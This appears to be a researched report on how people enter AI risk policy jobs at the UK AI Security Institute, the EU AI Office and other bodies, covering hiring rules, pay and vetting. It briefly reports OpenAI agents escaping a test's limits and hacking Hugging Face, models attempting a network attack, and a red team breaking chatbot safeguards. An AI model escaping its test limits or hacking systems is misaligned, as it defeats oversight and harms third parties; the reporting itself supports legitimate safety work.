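# How People Enter AI Risk Policy Work in London, Brussels and Other Centres Outside the United States

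## Which institutions outside Washington employ people on AI risk, and on what terms?

AI risk policy work is paid work on rules, tests, advice or negotiations that aim to limit serious harm from advanced AI. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) cites a European Commission list of such harms. It includes cyberattacks, AI systems that escape human control, the manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials. The best-known employers outside the United States are two young public bodies in London and Brussels. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced what is now the UK AI Security Institute in November 2023, and the Commission's AI Office dates from 2024. International organisations and other national governments also hire for this work.

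The jobs vary a good deal. A model tester measures what an AI model can do. In one test at the UK institute in spring 2026, models attempted a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The tester sets up the exercise, runs the model through it and writes up how far the model got, for readers who mostly cannot check the code.

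A lawyer at the AI Office might draft a request for information, a legally binding demand for documents. The Office sent its first ones on 29 August 2026 to developers of general-purpose AI models (models usable for many tasks, such as those behind chatbots), according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The lawyer must state the request's legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. More than 30 companies received requests about copyright and training data alone.

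Policy officials spend much of their time answering questions from politicians. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the British AI minister about a July incident in which several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked the platform Hugging Face. She also asked whether voluntary commitments by AI companies were still enough, and requested a publishable reply by 18 September. An official drafting that reply has two weeks to collect the facts, agree a position on legislation with other departments and write an answer the minister can defend in public.

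Negotiators also have assistants. The United Kingdom takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI around four guardrails, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. One guardrail is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing their risks. An assistant might compare that wording with what each of the other governments has already signed, and note which governments are likely to object to the word "independent" and what they might accept instead.

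### The main employers

In London, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests advanced models and reports to ministers, security agencies and the companies themselves, but has no regulatory power. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when Burnham's government announced it was breaking up the department. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI and AI strategy go to the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet, alongside a new AI Taskforce. Online safety goes to the culture department, and science goes to a renamed business department. Anyone following older advice to "apply to DSIT" now has to find out which of these departments has the job they want.

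The EU AI Office in Brussels is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and impose fines. Two of its six units, AI Safety (A.3) and Regulation and Compliance (A.2), do most of its work on risk. AI Safety supervises the most capable models.

In Paris, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, advises governments and compares their policies but cannot impose fines. It maintains the AI Principles that its members adopted in 2019 and collects data on national AI policies. It also runs the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental group. EU documents use the same initials for general-purpose AI.

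Several United Nations bodies work on AI. In Geneva, the International Telecommunication Union works on technical standards and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research studies military uses of AI. In New York, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies supports talks between member states on AI governance. The General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and are not UN employees.

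Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have institutes similar to AISI, The New York Times reported in May 2026. National regulators in the EU enforce the AI Act for most systems other than general-purpose AI models. In Germany, the Federal Network Agency coordinates enforcement and the financial regulator BaFin covers banks and insurers, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026). Much of these regulators' work concerns uses such as software that ranks job applicants, so only some of their posts count as AI risk policy work.

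### Employment categories

People in the same office can have quite different contracts, and the type of contract largely determines who selects them, how long they can stay and what they can do next.

| Category | How the person gets the post | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| **United Kingdom** | | |
| Permanent civil servant | Open competition on merit | No end date |
| Fixed-term appointee | Open competition, or an appointment by exception | Until a date in the contract |
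| Special adviser | A minister's personal choice, with the prime minister's approval | At most as long as the minister stays in office |
| **European Union** | | |
| Official | EU-wide open competition | Permanent after probation |
| Temporary agent | Selection for a particular post | Usually a fixed term, renewable |
| Contract agent | Standardised test and interview | Fixed term; up to six years at the AI Office |
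| Seconded national expert | Home employer lends the person and goes on paying the salary | Normally up to four years |
| **International organisations** | | |
| Staff member | Advertised competition | Often a fixed term, renewable |
| Consultant | A contract for a defined piece of work | Weeks to months, sometimes longer |
| Sponsored junior officer | Selection from candidates whom a sponsoring government agrees to fund | Usually two to three years |

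The British categories all depend on one rule. Section 10 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires selection "on merit on the basis of fair and open competition", and section 11 requires an independent regulator, the Civil Service Commission, to interpret those words, which it did in *Recruitment Principles 2018*. In practice, a department advertises the post, judges every applicant against the same criteria and appoints the best one. According to the Commission's *Recruitment*, its commissioners chair most competitions for externally advertised posts at director level, and all of them at the two grades above. A rejected applicant can complain to the Commission that a department broke the Principles, but only after complaining to the department, and the Commission will not re-mark scores.

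Section 12 of the same Act permits appointments without such a competition. The Civil Service Commission has defined ten categories of exception, listed in its *Exceptions*. Those relevant to AI work cover temporary appointments, secondments and highly specialist skills, and another allows some appointees to be made permanent. Departments can make most temporary appointments on their own authority, and the Commission audits them afterwards. The Commission must approve an exception in advance if the post is at director level or the salary reaches the minimum for a director, whatever the grade. The salary condition can apply to a machine learning specialist who manages nobody. AISI has also had its own exemptions from normal hiring.

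Exceptions to competitive recruitment are legal and fairly routine, but they attract attention. After public interest in several cases, the Civil Service Commission reviewed the exceptions that departments had made on their own authority in July and August 2024. It was "largely satisfied" but made six recommendations, including that departments justify each exception clearly and track its use. When it checked again in December 2025, about half of the organisations had carried out the recommendations in full and the rest in part. A manager who uses an exception to hire an expert quickly should expect to explain in writing why a competition would not work.

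Special advisers are exempt from the merit rule. They are temporary civil servants picked by a minister, and they may give political advice, which other civil servants may not. Someone with the title "AI adviser" is not necessarily a special adviser in this legal sense.

In Brussels, newcomers to the AI Office are most likely to come across contract agent jobs. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call that closed on 8 September, offered about 40 of these jobs over 2027, for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. The first contract lasts one year, and extensions can bring the total to six years. Applicants must be EU citizens, know one official EU language thoroughly and a second satisfactorily, and register separately in the EU's database of candidates. The Commission made the recruitment subject to the 2027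 budget and reserved the right to stop it.

*Misuse Red Team*, a September 2026 vacancy notice from the AI Security Institute (AISI), gave a salary range of £65,000 to £145,000 and invited applicants of any nationality, but cautioned that AISI "may" be able to hire them. About half of the top salary is a technical allowance added to a base of £74,605. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base, so it equals roughly 15% of the top salary. Secondees may get other benefits. Selection has up to six stages, from an initial assessment to a final interview with senior leaders.

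At international organisations, governments pay for junior officers, usually their own nationals, so even an excellent candidate from a country without a sponsorship programme may have no access to this route.

### From training to a senior post

Advice on entering the field usually assumes four stages. People first train, for example through a degree, a course or the taught part of a fellowship. They then spend some months at a host organisation on a placement that a fellowship programme pays for. Next they get a first post, perhaps as a contract agent or a fixed-term appointee, and later a senior post with responsibility for a team or a policy.

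Employment law can prevent people from staying on in two cases. A placement normally gives no right to a job, so a fellow who has spent six months in a British department still has to win an open competition or qualify for an exception. A contract agent at the AI Office can stay beyond six years only by obtaining another kind of contract, for instance by passing the competition for officials.

Many senior people have also skipped the early stages. According to the New York Times, as of May 2026 AISI's interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency; its chair, Ian Hogarth, had been a technology investor; and one team leader, Xander Davies, was a 25-year-old who joined after attending Harvard. The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had led a governance team at OpenAI. None of these short biographies includes a placement, but they are weak evidence about ordinary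 recruits, because newspapers pick striking people and a new organisation has to fill its senior posts from outside. By 30 November 2026 AISI had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Vacancy notices are the most plentiful source. They show what an employer asks for and pays, but not who got the job. They can also overstate demand and requirements. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had eight listings on its job board in October 2026, and at least four were "expressions of interest", which collect names for posts that may not open. The European Commission likewise stores the forms submitted to the AI Office's call and consults them when a vacancy arises. AISI's red team notice lists experience only as examples, so a researcher who counts each item as a requirement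 will overestimate the bar.

Official headcounts for the AI Security Institute (AISI) are inconsistent. One page of its website still listed "over 30 technical staff" in early 2026, while another listed more than 100 in June, plus policy and operations teams. In May, the New York Times had put the entire workforce at "roughly 100". The first figure is evidently old, and the other two probably differ in whom they count, so a growth rate calculated from the three would be meaningless. Official sources also disagree about the parent department. AISI's website still named DSIT on 30 November 2026, although the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page places it in the Cabinet Office.

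The AI Office's staff numbers present the same difficulty. The European Commission's *European AI Office* gave a total of more than 125 in May 2026, including administrative assistants and the units that promote AI research and adoption. In July, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted only the 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Three days later, McNeil reported that the Office was adding 38 people. Yet The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* still put the total at around 125 in October. Perhaps the 38 had not arrived, or journalists were repeating the old number. The figure of 36 is the better guide to the size of the team that handles advanced AI, though it leaves out the lawyers in a separate unit.

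Headcounts also mix filled posts with approved ones. In September 2024 the Incubator for AI, a British government team that builds AI tools for the public sector, had the equivalent of 43 full-time staff against an agreed 70 (Trendall, 2024, *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT*). The team may have lacked good candidates, offered too little pay to attract them, or simply not finished recruiting, since it was less than a year old. New funding does not necessarily mean more staff either. The British government promised AISI a further £120 million in October 2026 (AFP, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), which could go to computing power as easily as to staff.

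Fellowship programmes publish reports on their own alumni, typically including the share who now work in the field. That share doesn't show how many would have entered the field without the programme. A selective fellowship admits people who were likely to find such jobs anyway, so a high share may reflect good selection more than good training. Former fellows who left the field are also less likely to answer the survey, and the programme itself usually decides what counts as success.

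Surveys of hiring managers give the most direct evidence of whether candidates are scarce, because managers see applicants whom nobody else sees. But there are few such managers, and those who respond may be the ones with the hardest vacancies to fill. When they report a lack of good candidates, the cause may be low pay or a hiring process that takes months.

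## How did the UK AI Security Institute bring machine learning researchers into government?

AISI grew out of a meeting at 10 Downing Street in 2023 between Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak later told The New York Times that the pace of development "was surprising even to them". His government set up the Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November.

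The taskforce's managers came from the centre of government. Ollie Ilott, the founding director, had been deputy principal private secretary to the prime minister and had worked on strategy in the Cabinet Office's COVID taskforce, according to his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Nate Burnikell, the head of safety, had also worked on the COVID response and on the scheme that found homes for Ukrainian refugees, according to his biography, *Nate Burnikell*.

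The scientific leaders came from universities and AI companies. Yarin Gal, a machine learning professor at Oxford, was an early research director. Chris Summerfield, another research director, also came from Oxford. Geoffrey Irving, who had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, joined in December 2023 and started work in April 2024. Jade Leung also came from OpenAI.

Irving soon began recruiting others. He wrote an essay for the institute's website, *Why I joined AISI*, to persuade other technical people to follow him, and noted that those who asked about his move were often considering a similar one. A researcher at a leading company may worry that a government team will have nobody to learn from, or that former colleagues will think less of the work, and a respected senior colleague eases both worries. AISI also used its senior hires to attract applicants. Its vacancy notice *Research Scientist,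 AISI* advertises colleagues from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. It's difficult to say how much these hires helped later recruitment, because the institute's budget and access to new models were growing at the same time.

That access is probably the institute's strongest attraction after its people. In April 2026 AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the company announced the model, The New York Times reported. AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing facilities, according to its *About* page. Irving had expected to give up technical research for policy advice when he left DeepMind, because he thought most useful safety work needed a company's models and scale. In *Reflections on AISI*, which he wrote as he prepared to leave the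 institute in 2026, he called that view "a bad take". He wrote that some work still goes more smoothly inside a company, such as experiments that need full access to the internals of the newest models. But company safety teams tend to choose from a fairly narrow range of strategies, which leaves plenty for outsiders to do.

### The exception from open competition

By law, a department normally had to appoint researchers through a fair and open competition. Companies competing for these researchers usually take about a week from application to first day, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). A civil service advert usually stays open for longer than that before anyone reads the applications.

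Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Commission exempt an appointment if the needs of the civil service justify it or if it allows the civil service to take part in a government employment scheme. DSIT, then AISI's parent department, relied in effect on the first ground when it approached the Commission in 2024. Its business case argued that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent strategic goal, and that the roles needed highly specialised AI skills unavailable elsewhere in government.

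The Commission tried a new approach with AISI, which it called "Class Approvals". Rather than considering requests one person at a time, it approved a category of appointment in advance and set limits on the type of role and on how AISI chose people for it. For example, if AISI wanted to hire a specialist in breaking the safeguards of AI models, at a salary high enough to need the Commission's consent, the department would ordinarily have to make a case for that person and wait for an answer. Under a Class Approval, AISI would check that the job falls within the agreed category, put the candidate through the agreed technical and behavioural interviews, make the appointment and report it.

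The pilot covered only a small number of people at first. The Commission monitored whether AISI kept to the conditions, then expanded the pilot and raised the number of exceptions that DSIT could use. It called this "earned autonomy". Irving made a similar point from AISI's side, writing that when a team in government does things differently and gets results, people tend to give it more freedom. The Commission publishes the exceptions it approves at director level (Pay Band 2) and above. It has since offered Class Approvals to other, unnamed organisations.

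Leung and Kate Owen, the Commission's chief executive, both praise the scheme in the January account. They are hardly neutral, since Leung ran the institute's technical side and Owen ran the regulator that approved its requests. The account gives no figures for how many people AISI hired this way, how long each appointment took or how these recruits compared with people hired through open competitions. The published list of senior exceptions doesn't give the total either, because it leaves out the more junior specialists.

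Class Approvals also came too late to explain the earliest senior hires. Gal and Irving had both joined before DSIT made its case in 2024, so the government must have appointed them by some other lawful route. Class Approvals more plausibly helped with the growth that followed. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* describes that growth as "from dozens to hundreds of staff" in the two years to October 2026.

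### Pay

The AI Security Institute pays a technical allowance on top of base salary, in the same pay cheque. Its vacancy for a *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, which closed on 19 July 2026, gives the full scale. The last column of this table shows the employer's pension contribution, calculated for each level.

| Level | Total salary | Base salary | Technical allowance | Employer's pension contribution |
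|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £21,613 |

An engineer who joins at the bottom of level 5 has a base salary of £61,620, roughly what a London department pays a grade 7, the grade of many policy team leaders. An allowance of £43,380 brings the salary to £105,000, about 70% more than a policy colleague of similar rank earns. AISI also contributes £17,851 a year to the engineer's pension, calculated on the base salary alone. A civil servant whose entire £105,000 was base pay would receive a contribution of £30,419, over £12,000 more.

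Even the top of this scale is far below what AI companies offer. Technical workers at leading AI companies can easily earn packages worth seven figures in dollars, and a few have received hundreds of millions, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. AISI's maximum of £145,000 is about $193,000 at May 2026 exchange rates, less than a fifth of $1 million. The institute is therefore competing for people who would accept a large pay cut, and the allowance makes that cut smaller. Its pay compares better with that of other public employers, and Transformer contrasted it with the EU AI Office's rigid scales.

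AISI's total salaries don't seem to have kept up with civil service pay rises. The research scientist notice, which looks older because it names DSIT and has lower base salaries, gives a level 5 base of £55,805. The base in the other notice is £5,815 higher, but the level 5 total is the same, so the allowance is lower by that amount. A new recruit in July 2026 therefore got a better pension than an earlier one but the same total salary before tax.

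The older notice also lists an employer pension contribution of £24,624 on a salary of £85,000, which is 28.97% of the whole salary. In the newer notices, the percentage applies only to base salary, which gives £13,719 at level 4. The higher figure may come from standard DSIT text, so candidates comparing offers may want to ask which calculation applies.

### Selection, nationality and vetting

According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, applicants for technical roles usually send a CV and a short written statement, take one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test, and have two to four interviews, including one with the leadership. The institute adapts the process to the role and the candidate. With so many steps before any vetting, it is unlikely to hire as fast as a company that takes a week, even with a Class Approval.

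The coding tests reflect what technical staff do. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer* vacancy, which closed on 21 June 2026, was for a team that studies how AI affects society. One possible project was an experiment in which several people and AI participants talk and play a game together. Applicants had to be able to write maintainable Python code, understand recent machine learning papers, and know data engineering, machine learning engineering or web development. The July security vacancy didn't require a background in security, as AISI wanted good engineers who could learn it on the job.

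The AI Security Institute also seeks researchers who don't fit an existing job. Its 2026 *Expression of Interest* invites researchers whose ideas about controlling and investigating future AI agents fall outside the institute's current work. Recruiters promise to contact them if a suitable role opens there or in a related government team. This is closer to how a research laboratory recruits, since a department normally defines a post before looking for someone to fill it.

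AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and can sponsor visas. Applicants for non-technical roles must meet the ordinary civil service nationality rules, for example through Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain or settled status under the EU scheme.

Individual notices follow the split less neatly. DSIT advertised the research scientist vacancy, a technical job at levels 4 to 6, under fair and open competition. Yet it applied the ordinary nationality list and refused to sponsor visas for the job, although it held a licence to do so. The July security vacancy covers the same levels, is open to applicants of any nationality and contains no statement about open competition. An American researcher living in California could have applied for the security job but not the research job. The wider nationality rule seems to go with appointments by exception,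 though AISI doesn't state this and the two are legally separate. Applicants therefore need to check each notice, since its terms may differ from those on the careers page.

In the open competition, AISI's recruiters scored each CV and personal statement against a fixed list of essential criteria, then interviewed the best candidates. They could keep successful candidates on a reserve list for 12 months and offer a similar job at a lower grade to someone who narrowly missed the standard.

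Everyone needs a criminal record check and the baseline security check for government staff, and AISI strongly prefers people who are eligible for the counter-terrorist check. Some jobs also require higher clearance. The July security post required Security Check clearance, for which a candidate should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years. The careers page gives only two or more years for both the counter-terrorist check and Security Check clearance, and ten or more for Developed Vetting, the highest level. These residence requirements can exclude people from jobs that the nationality rules leave open to them. AISI can sponsor a visa for a researcher from San Francisco, but that researcher may be limited to jobs that need no clearance.

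### Policy, strategy and operations roles

In August 2025, AISI said that about 90 of its roughly 250 staff were technical. Its other staff include people from 10 Downing Street, the national security community, start-ups and large companies.

Policy staff turn test results into advice, usually with the researchers. Irving recalls meetings at which experts in machine learning, law, policy and the civil service worked out how the government should deal with AI. In his first few days he had to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, promises that AI companies made in 2024. Strategy staff help the leadership set priorities and carry them out. Brigit Goebelbecker did this for two years as a strategy principal, working across the policy, research and operations teams. Operations staff keep the institute running, and some are engineers, such as those who look after its workplace technology.

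Selection for these roles is shorter. Applicants send a CV and have two to four interviews, including one with the leadership, and sometimes give a presentation or do a take-home task. AISI doesn't require answers in the STAR format (situation, task, action, result) that many civil service interviewers expect. It suggests that candidates prepare to discuss their past work and how they would tackle the job's problems. This should help people from outside government, who may never have practised the format, but the stricter nationality rules exclude some foreign nationals whom AISI could hire as engineers.

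AISI mentions the technical allowance only for technical jobs, so policy and operations staff presumably earn close to ordinary civil service salaries. They can still rise to run technical work. Burnikell, a career official, for example, became deputy director of the research unit, where he set the research strategy and led the teams that test models.

### Staff numbers, budget and leadership

AISI listed more than 100 technical staff in June 2026, up from about 90 in August 2025. Both figures are the institute's own, and "more than 100" is only a lower limit, so the rate of growth can't be calculated from them.

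AISI's budget is about £66 million a year. The government also gave it £240 million in 2025, according to Mint, while The New York Times put its total government backing at £360 million. These sums probably overlap and cover different periods, so they can't simply be added together. The equivalent American agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gets about $10 million a year.

In the Budget of 28 October 2026, the government promised AISI an extra £120 million, but AFP did not report how many years the money would cover. It would nearly triple the institute's annual budget if spent in one year, but raise it by less than half if spread over four. The same package included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which may want to hire some of the same people.

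Salaries probably take up a modest part of this money. A hundred technical staff at the bottom of level 6 would cost about £14.7 million a year, or 22% of £66 million, including pensions but not employer's tax. AISI also has to pay for other staff and computing, but it could probably afford to pay its best researchers more than £145,000. That ceiling is therefore more likely to reflect what the government is prepared to defend in public.

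The institute has had three directors in three years. All three had worked in government before they took charge, and researchers have led the science. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported in autumn 2025 that Adam Beaumont, who had worked in government since 2007, was replacing Ilott. Ilott now leads the government's AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026 and Henry de Zoete took over, with Burnikell as chief strategy officer. De Zoete founded a technology company and was Sunak's AI adviser when the institute began.

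At the end of September 2026, Leung gave up her full-time jobs as chief technology officer and prime minister's AI adviser for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) said the prime minister would get a new adviser but named no new chief technology officer. Leung will also hold a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

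### Departures and fixed terms

Several of the people who built AISI have left. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a founding member and a leading figure behind the Bletchley summit, left in August 2024 after two years as a government policy adviser, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Gal is no longer a research director there. Irving left to return to California for family reasons and start a non-profit for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. He planned to keep advising AISI and was openly looking for people to do his old job. Goebelbecker left to run the Cooperative AI Foundation from October 2026.

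People also move between London and Brussels. Friederike Grosse-Holz went from AISI to the EU AI Office's safety unit, and Transformer found from LinkedIn posts that at least two people moved the other way in 2025. AISI loses experienced staff through moves like these, but they stay in the field, and Irving and Leung have stayed on as advisers.

None of the people who explained their departures mentioned pay, but people seldom do in public farewells. These cases can't show whether AISI loses staff unusually fast. That would require the number of leavers each year and the dates when contracts end, which AISI's published headcounts don't include. Senior people also attract more press coverage than engineers when they leave.

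Fixed terms can force some staff to leave. The Commission describes exceptions as a way to obtain highly specialist skills "for a fixed period". When that period ends, a researcher whom AISI hired by exception is in the same position as a fellow after a placement. Existing civil servants could apply for the research scientist vacancy, which was an open competition, but its nationality rules still applied to them. An American who joined on a sponsored visa might therefore have done the job for two years and still been ineligible to compete for it.

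### Criticism of the exemptions and of closeness to AI companies

The usual objection to appointments by exception is that nobody can know who else would have applied. AISI can use interviews to check that a candidate is good enough, but not that the candidate is the best available, which is the purpose of an open competition. Owen responds that the Commission applied its principles "with judgement, flexibility and close collaboration" and did not lower its standards. That is a fair reply for a rare specialist whom several companies want to hire, but a weaker one for jobs that many people could do. Similar questions arose over de Zoete's previous civil service job. For *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, Trendall (2026) asked DSIT whether it had advertised the post or considered anyone else. DSIT answered neither question, but said the appointment had complied with the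 rules.

Other critics worry about how close the institute is to the companies it tests. Matt Clifford, who helped build the 2023 taskforce, resigned in September 2026 as chair of ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, over his job at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* complained that customers, suppliers and policymakers "keep turning out to be the same small group of people", but acknowledged that nobody had accused Clifford of anything improper. ARIA and Anthropic maintain that the barrier between his two roles held. Clifford was not on AISI's staff, so his case is evidence more about the people around the institute than about its testers.

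One objection to hiring testers from the AI companies is that they may go easy on old colleagues or hope to return. But people who have never trained a large model would find it hard to test one well, and few other employers can teach that. AISI's results don't suggest leniency so far. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, The New York Times reported, and its red team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The companies then try to fix the problems.

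After AISI replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in 2025, AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to AISI's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, arguing that AI companies' models have security weaknesses that make them dangerous in military use. AISI still lists alignment, human control of AI systems and effects on society among its research areas, but the defence work may put off some of the academics it would like to hire.

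The institute's weakest point is that it tests models only with the companies' consent. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. In September 2026 AISI disclosed that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Reports that month also claimed that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until it had reviewed them. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express). He conceded that a country that relies on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". This dependence matters a good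 deal for recruitment, because early access to new models is one of the few things AISI can offer a researcher that a better-paid job at a single company cannot.

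## What other routes lead into AI policy work in the British government?

Other parts of the British government also hire people to work on AI, usually without AISI's large allowances or its exemptions. Digital units employ engineers, while policy teams, regulators and security bodies take people from many backgrounds. Only some of these jobs concern AI risk, and the others lead to such work only if people can move on from them.

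### Digital units

The home page of the Incubator for AI (i.AI), *Building a Better Britain with AI* (2026), lists products including Extract, which converts old planning documents into map data for councils, and Minute, which transcribes meetings to reduce council workers' paperwork. Another tool analyses responses to public consultations.

Little of this is AI risk policy work. An engineer working on Minute has to protect personal data and keep the transcripts accurate, but doesn't investigate whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Two projects come closer. One is a set of national benchmarks for checking whether AI tutors teach safely, effectively and in line with the curriculum. The other, Medguard, uses NHS data to evaluate whether AI could improve prescribing. Testing an AI tutor takes some of the same skills as testing a model's ability to hack, since both require deciding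 what counts as failure and writing tasks that reveal it.

The Incubator selects engineers through a short conversation, a take-home technical test and up to three interviews, according to its 2026 vacancy *Lead Full Stack Engineer*. The criteria for that job cover experience, such as leading the technical direction of a product, and don't include a degree. Candidates must meet the usual civil service nationality rules and get Security Check clearance, which normally requires having lived in the UK for two of the past five years.

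Incubator engineers also get a technical allowance, but it is much smaller than AISI's. A lead engineer in London has the same base salary as an AISI researcher at level 6, £74,605. The Incubator adds between £7,750 and £22,600 to this, and AISI adds more than £50,000. Engineers one grade lower can get an allowance of up to £20,100, according to *Senior Full Stack Engineer* (2026). Base salaries in Bristol and Manchester are nearly £5,000 lower than in London.

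It is unclear which department the Incubator now belongs to. In 2025 it joined the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website and other shared online services. When the UK government broke up DSIT in July 2026, it moved GDS to the culture department but gave the Cabinet Office responsibility for AI adoption in the public sector. The Incubator's work could fit in either department, and its August vacancy didn't mention either one. On 6 August Onwurah complained that the distribution of DSIT's teams "remains unconfirmed" by ministers, according to Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026). The Incubator was still hiring in September, when its careers page advertised for AI engineers and for a strategy officer at a junior management grade, a job that might suit someone without a technical background.

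The data science team at 10 Downing Street, known as 10DS, analyses data for the prime minister's office. Laura Gilbert was its founding director from 2020 and set up the Incubator in 2023, according to her biography from OpenUK, an open-technology organisation. In 2021 Downing Street also launched an innovation fellowship, modelled on the Presidential Innovation Fellows in the United States, which aimed to improve public services by bringing outside technologists into government for a limited period. People can apply only when a call for applicants is open.

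Some departments have their own AI units. The Ministry of Justice advertised four permanent posts in its Justice AI Unit in June 2026 and five more, at grade 6, in September. The work is about problems in the justice system such as rising demand and staff shortages. But unlike a fellowship or a fixed-term contract, a permanent post lets the holder apply for vacancies open only to existing civil servants.

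### Moving from a digital unit into AI risk work

It is hard to find people who have moved from a government digital unit into AI policy, though the route looks sensible. Engineers in these units learn how government works, obtain clearance and use the newest models, and the Incubator promises them contact with experts in national security and AI research.

Gilbert left in January 2025 and now heads a programme on AI for government at the Ellison Institute of Technology in Oxford. According to her biography, she also spends a day a week at the Tony Blair Institute and another advising DSIT on AI. The Incubator's careers page lists two other former members, Oliver Normand, who went to Entrepreneurs First, which helps people start companies, and James Lowe, who went to Anthropic. Lowe's move is the closest to AI risk work, but the page gives only his employer, and many Anthropic employees work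 on neither policy nor safety.

None of the three joined AISI or an official team working on AI regulation. Three people are too few to show that such moves are rare, especially as the Incubator chose two of them for a recruitment page, where someone who left for a famous company is a better advertisement than someone who moved to another government office. For now, though, there is little evidence for this route. Someone who wants to work on AI risk and already meets AISI's requirements has little reason to go through the Incubator first.

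### Policy teams and the Fast Stream

There is better evidence for the policy route. Rebecca Anselmetti worked on regulation of the most advanced models at DSIT, including draft legislation and the Seoul commitments, and then became a research strategy manager at AISI, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Rebecca Anselmetti*. She already worked on AI risk at DSIT, so the move was a small change.

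Tiffany Perry came to AISI from jobs further removed from AI. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Tiffany Perry* describes her work in the trade department and then at the Scotland Office, where she led on constitutional legislation and served as private secretary to the Scottish secretary. At AISI she advised on national security and disclosure, which includes deciding what the institute can safely tell people about its findings. A former private secretary has had practice handling sensitive papers and judging what a minister needs to know.

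Other officials have also worked in private offices, the small teams that manage a minister's papers and meetings. Ilott came to AISI from the prime minister's private office and had once been a researcher at the Institute for Government, a think tank, according to his official biography. Oli Tao led policy on AI and copyright at DSIT, then became senior private secretary on AI to both the business secretary and the AI minister, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Oli Tao*. All four people discussed here had worked in government before they took their present or most recent AI role, and two had no obvious background in AI. But four careers are a small sample, and organisations tend to publish biographies of people who have done well.

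Most people join a policy team by winning an open competition for a particular job. Departments normally pay policy officials by grade, without a technical allowance. The Incubator's 2026 advert for a recruiter, *Senior Talent Partner*, gives a London range of £47,355 to £52,090 for a senior executive officer. A policy adviser at that grade would earn about the same. At grade 7 the London range is £61,620 to £68,570.

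The break-up of DSIT has made this route more complicated. Shortly before the break-up, Ilott was responsible for online harms, AI and other new technologies, AI adoption and the oversight of AISI, according to London Tech Week's *Ollie Ilot*. An official could then move from online safety to AI regulation without changing departments, but the same move now means leaving the culture department for the Cabinet Office. Hogarth, AISI's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* (2026). Departures would create some vacancies but also remove people who could train the newcomers.

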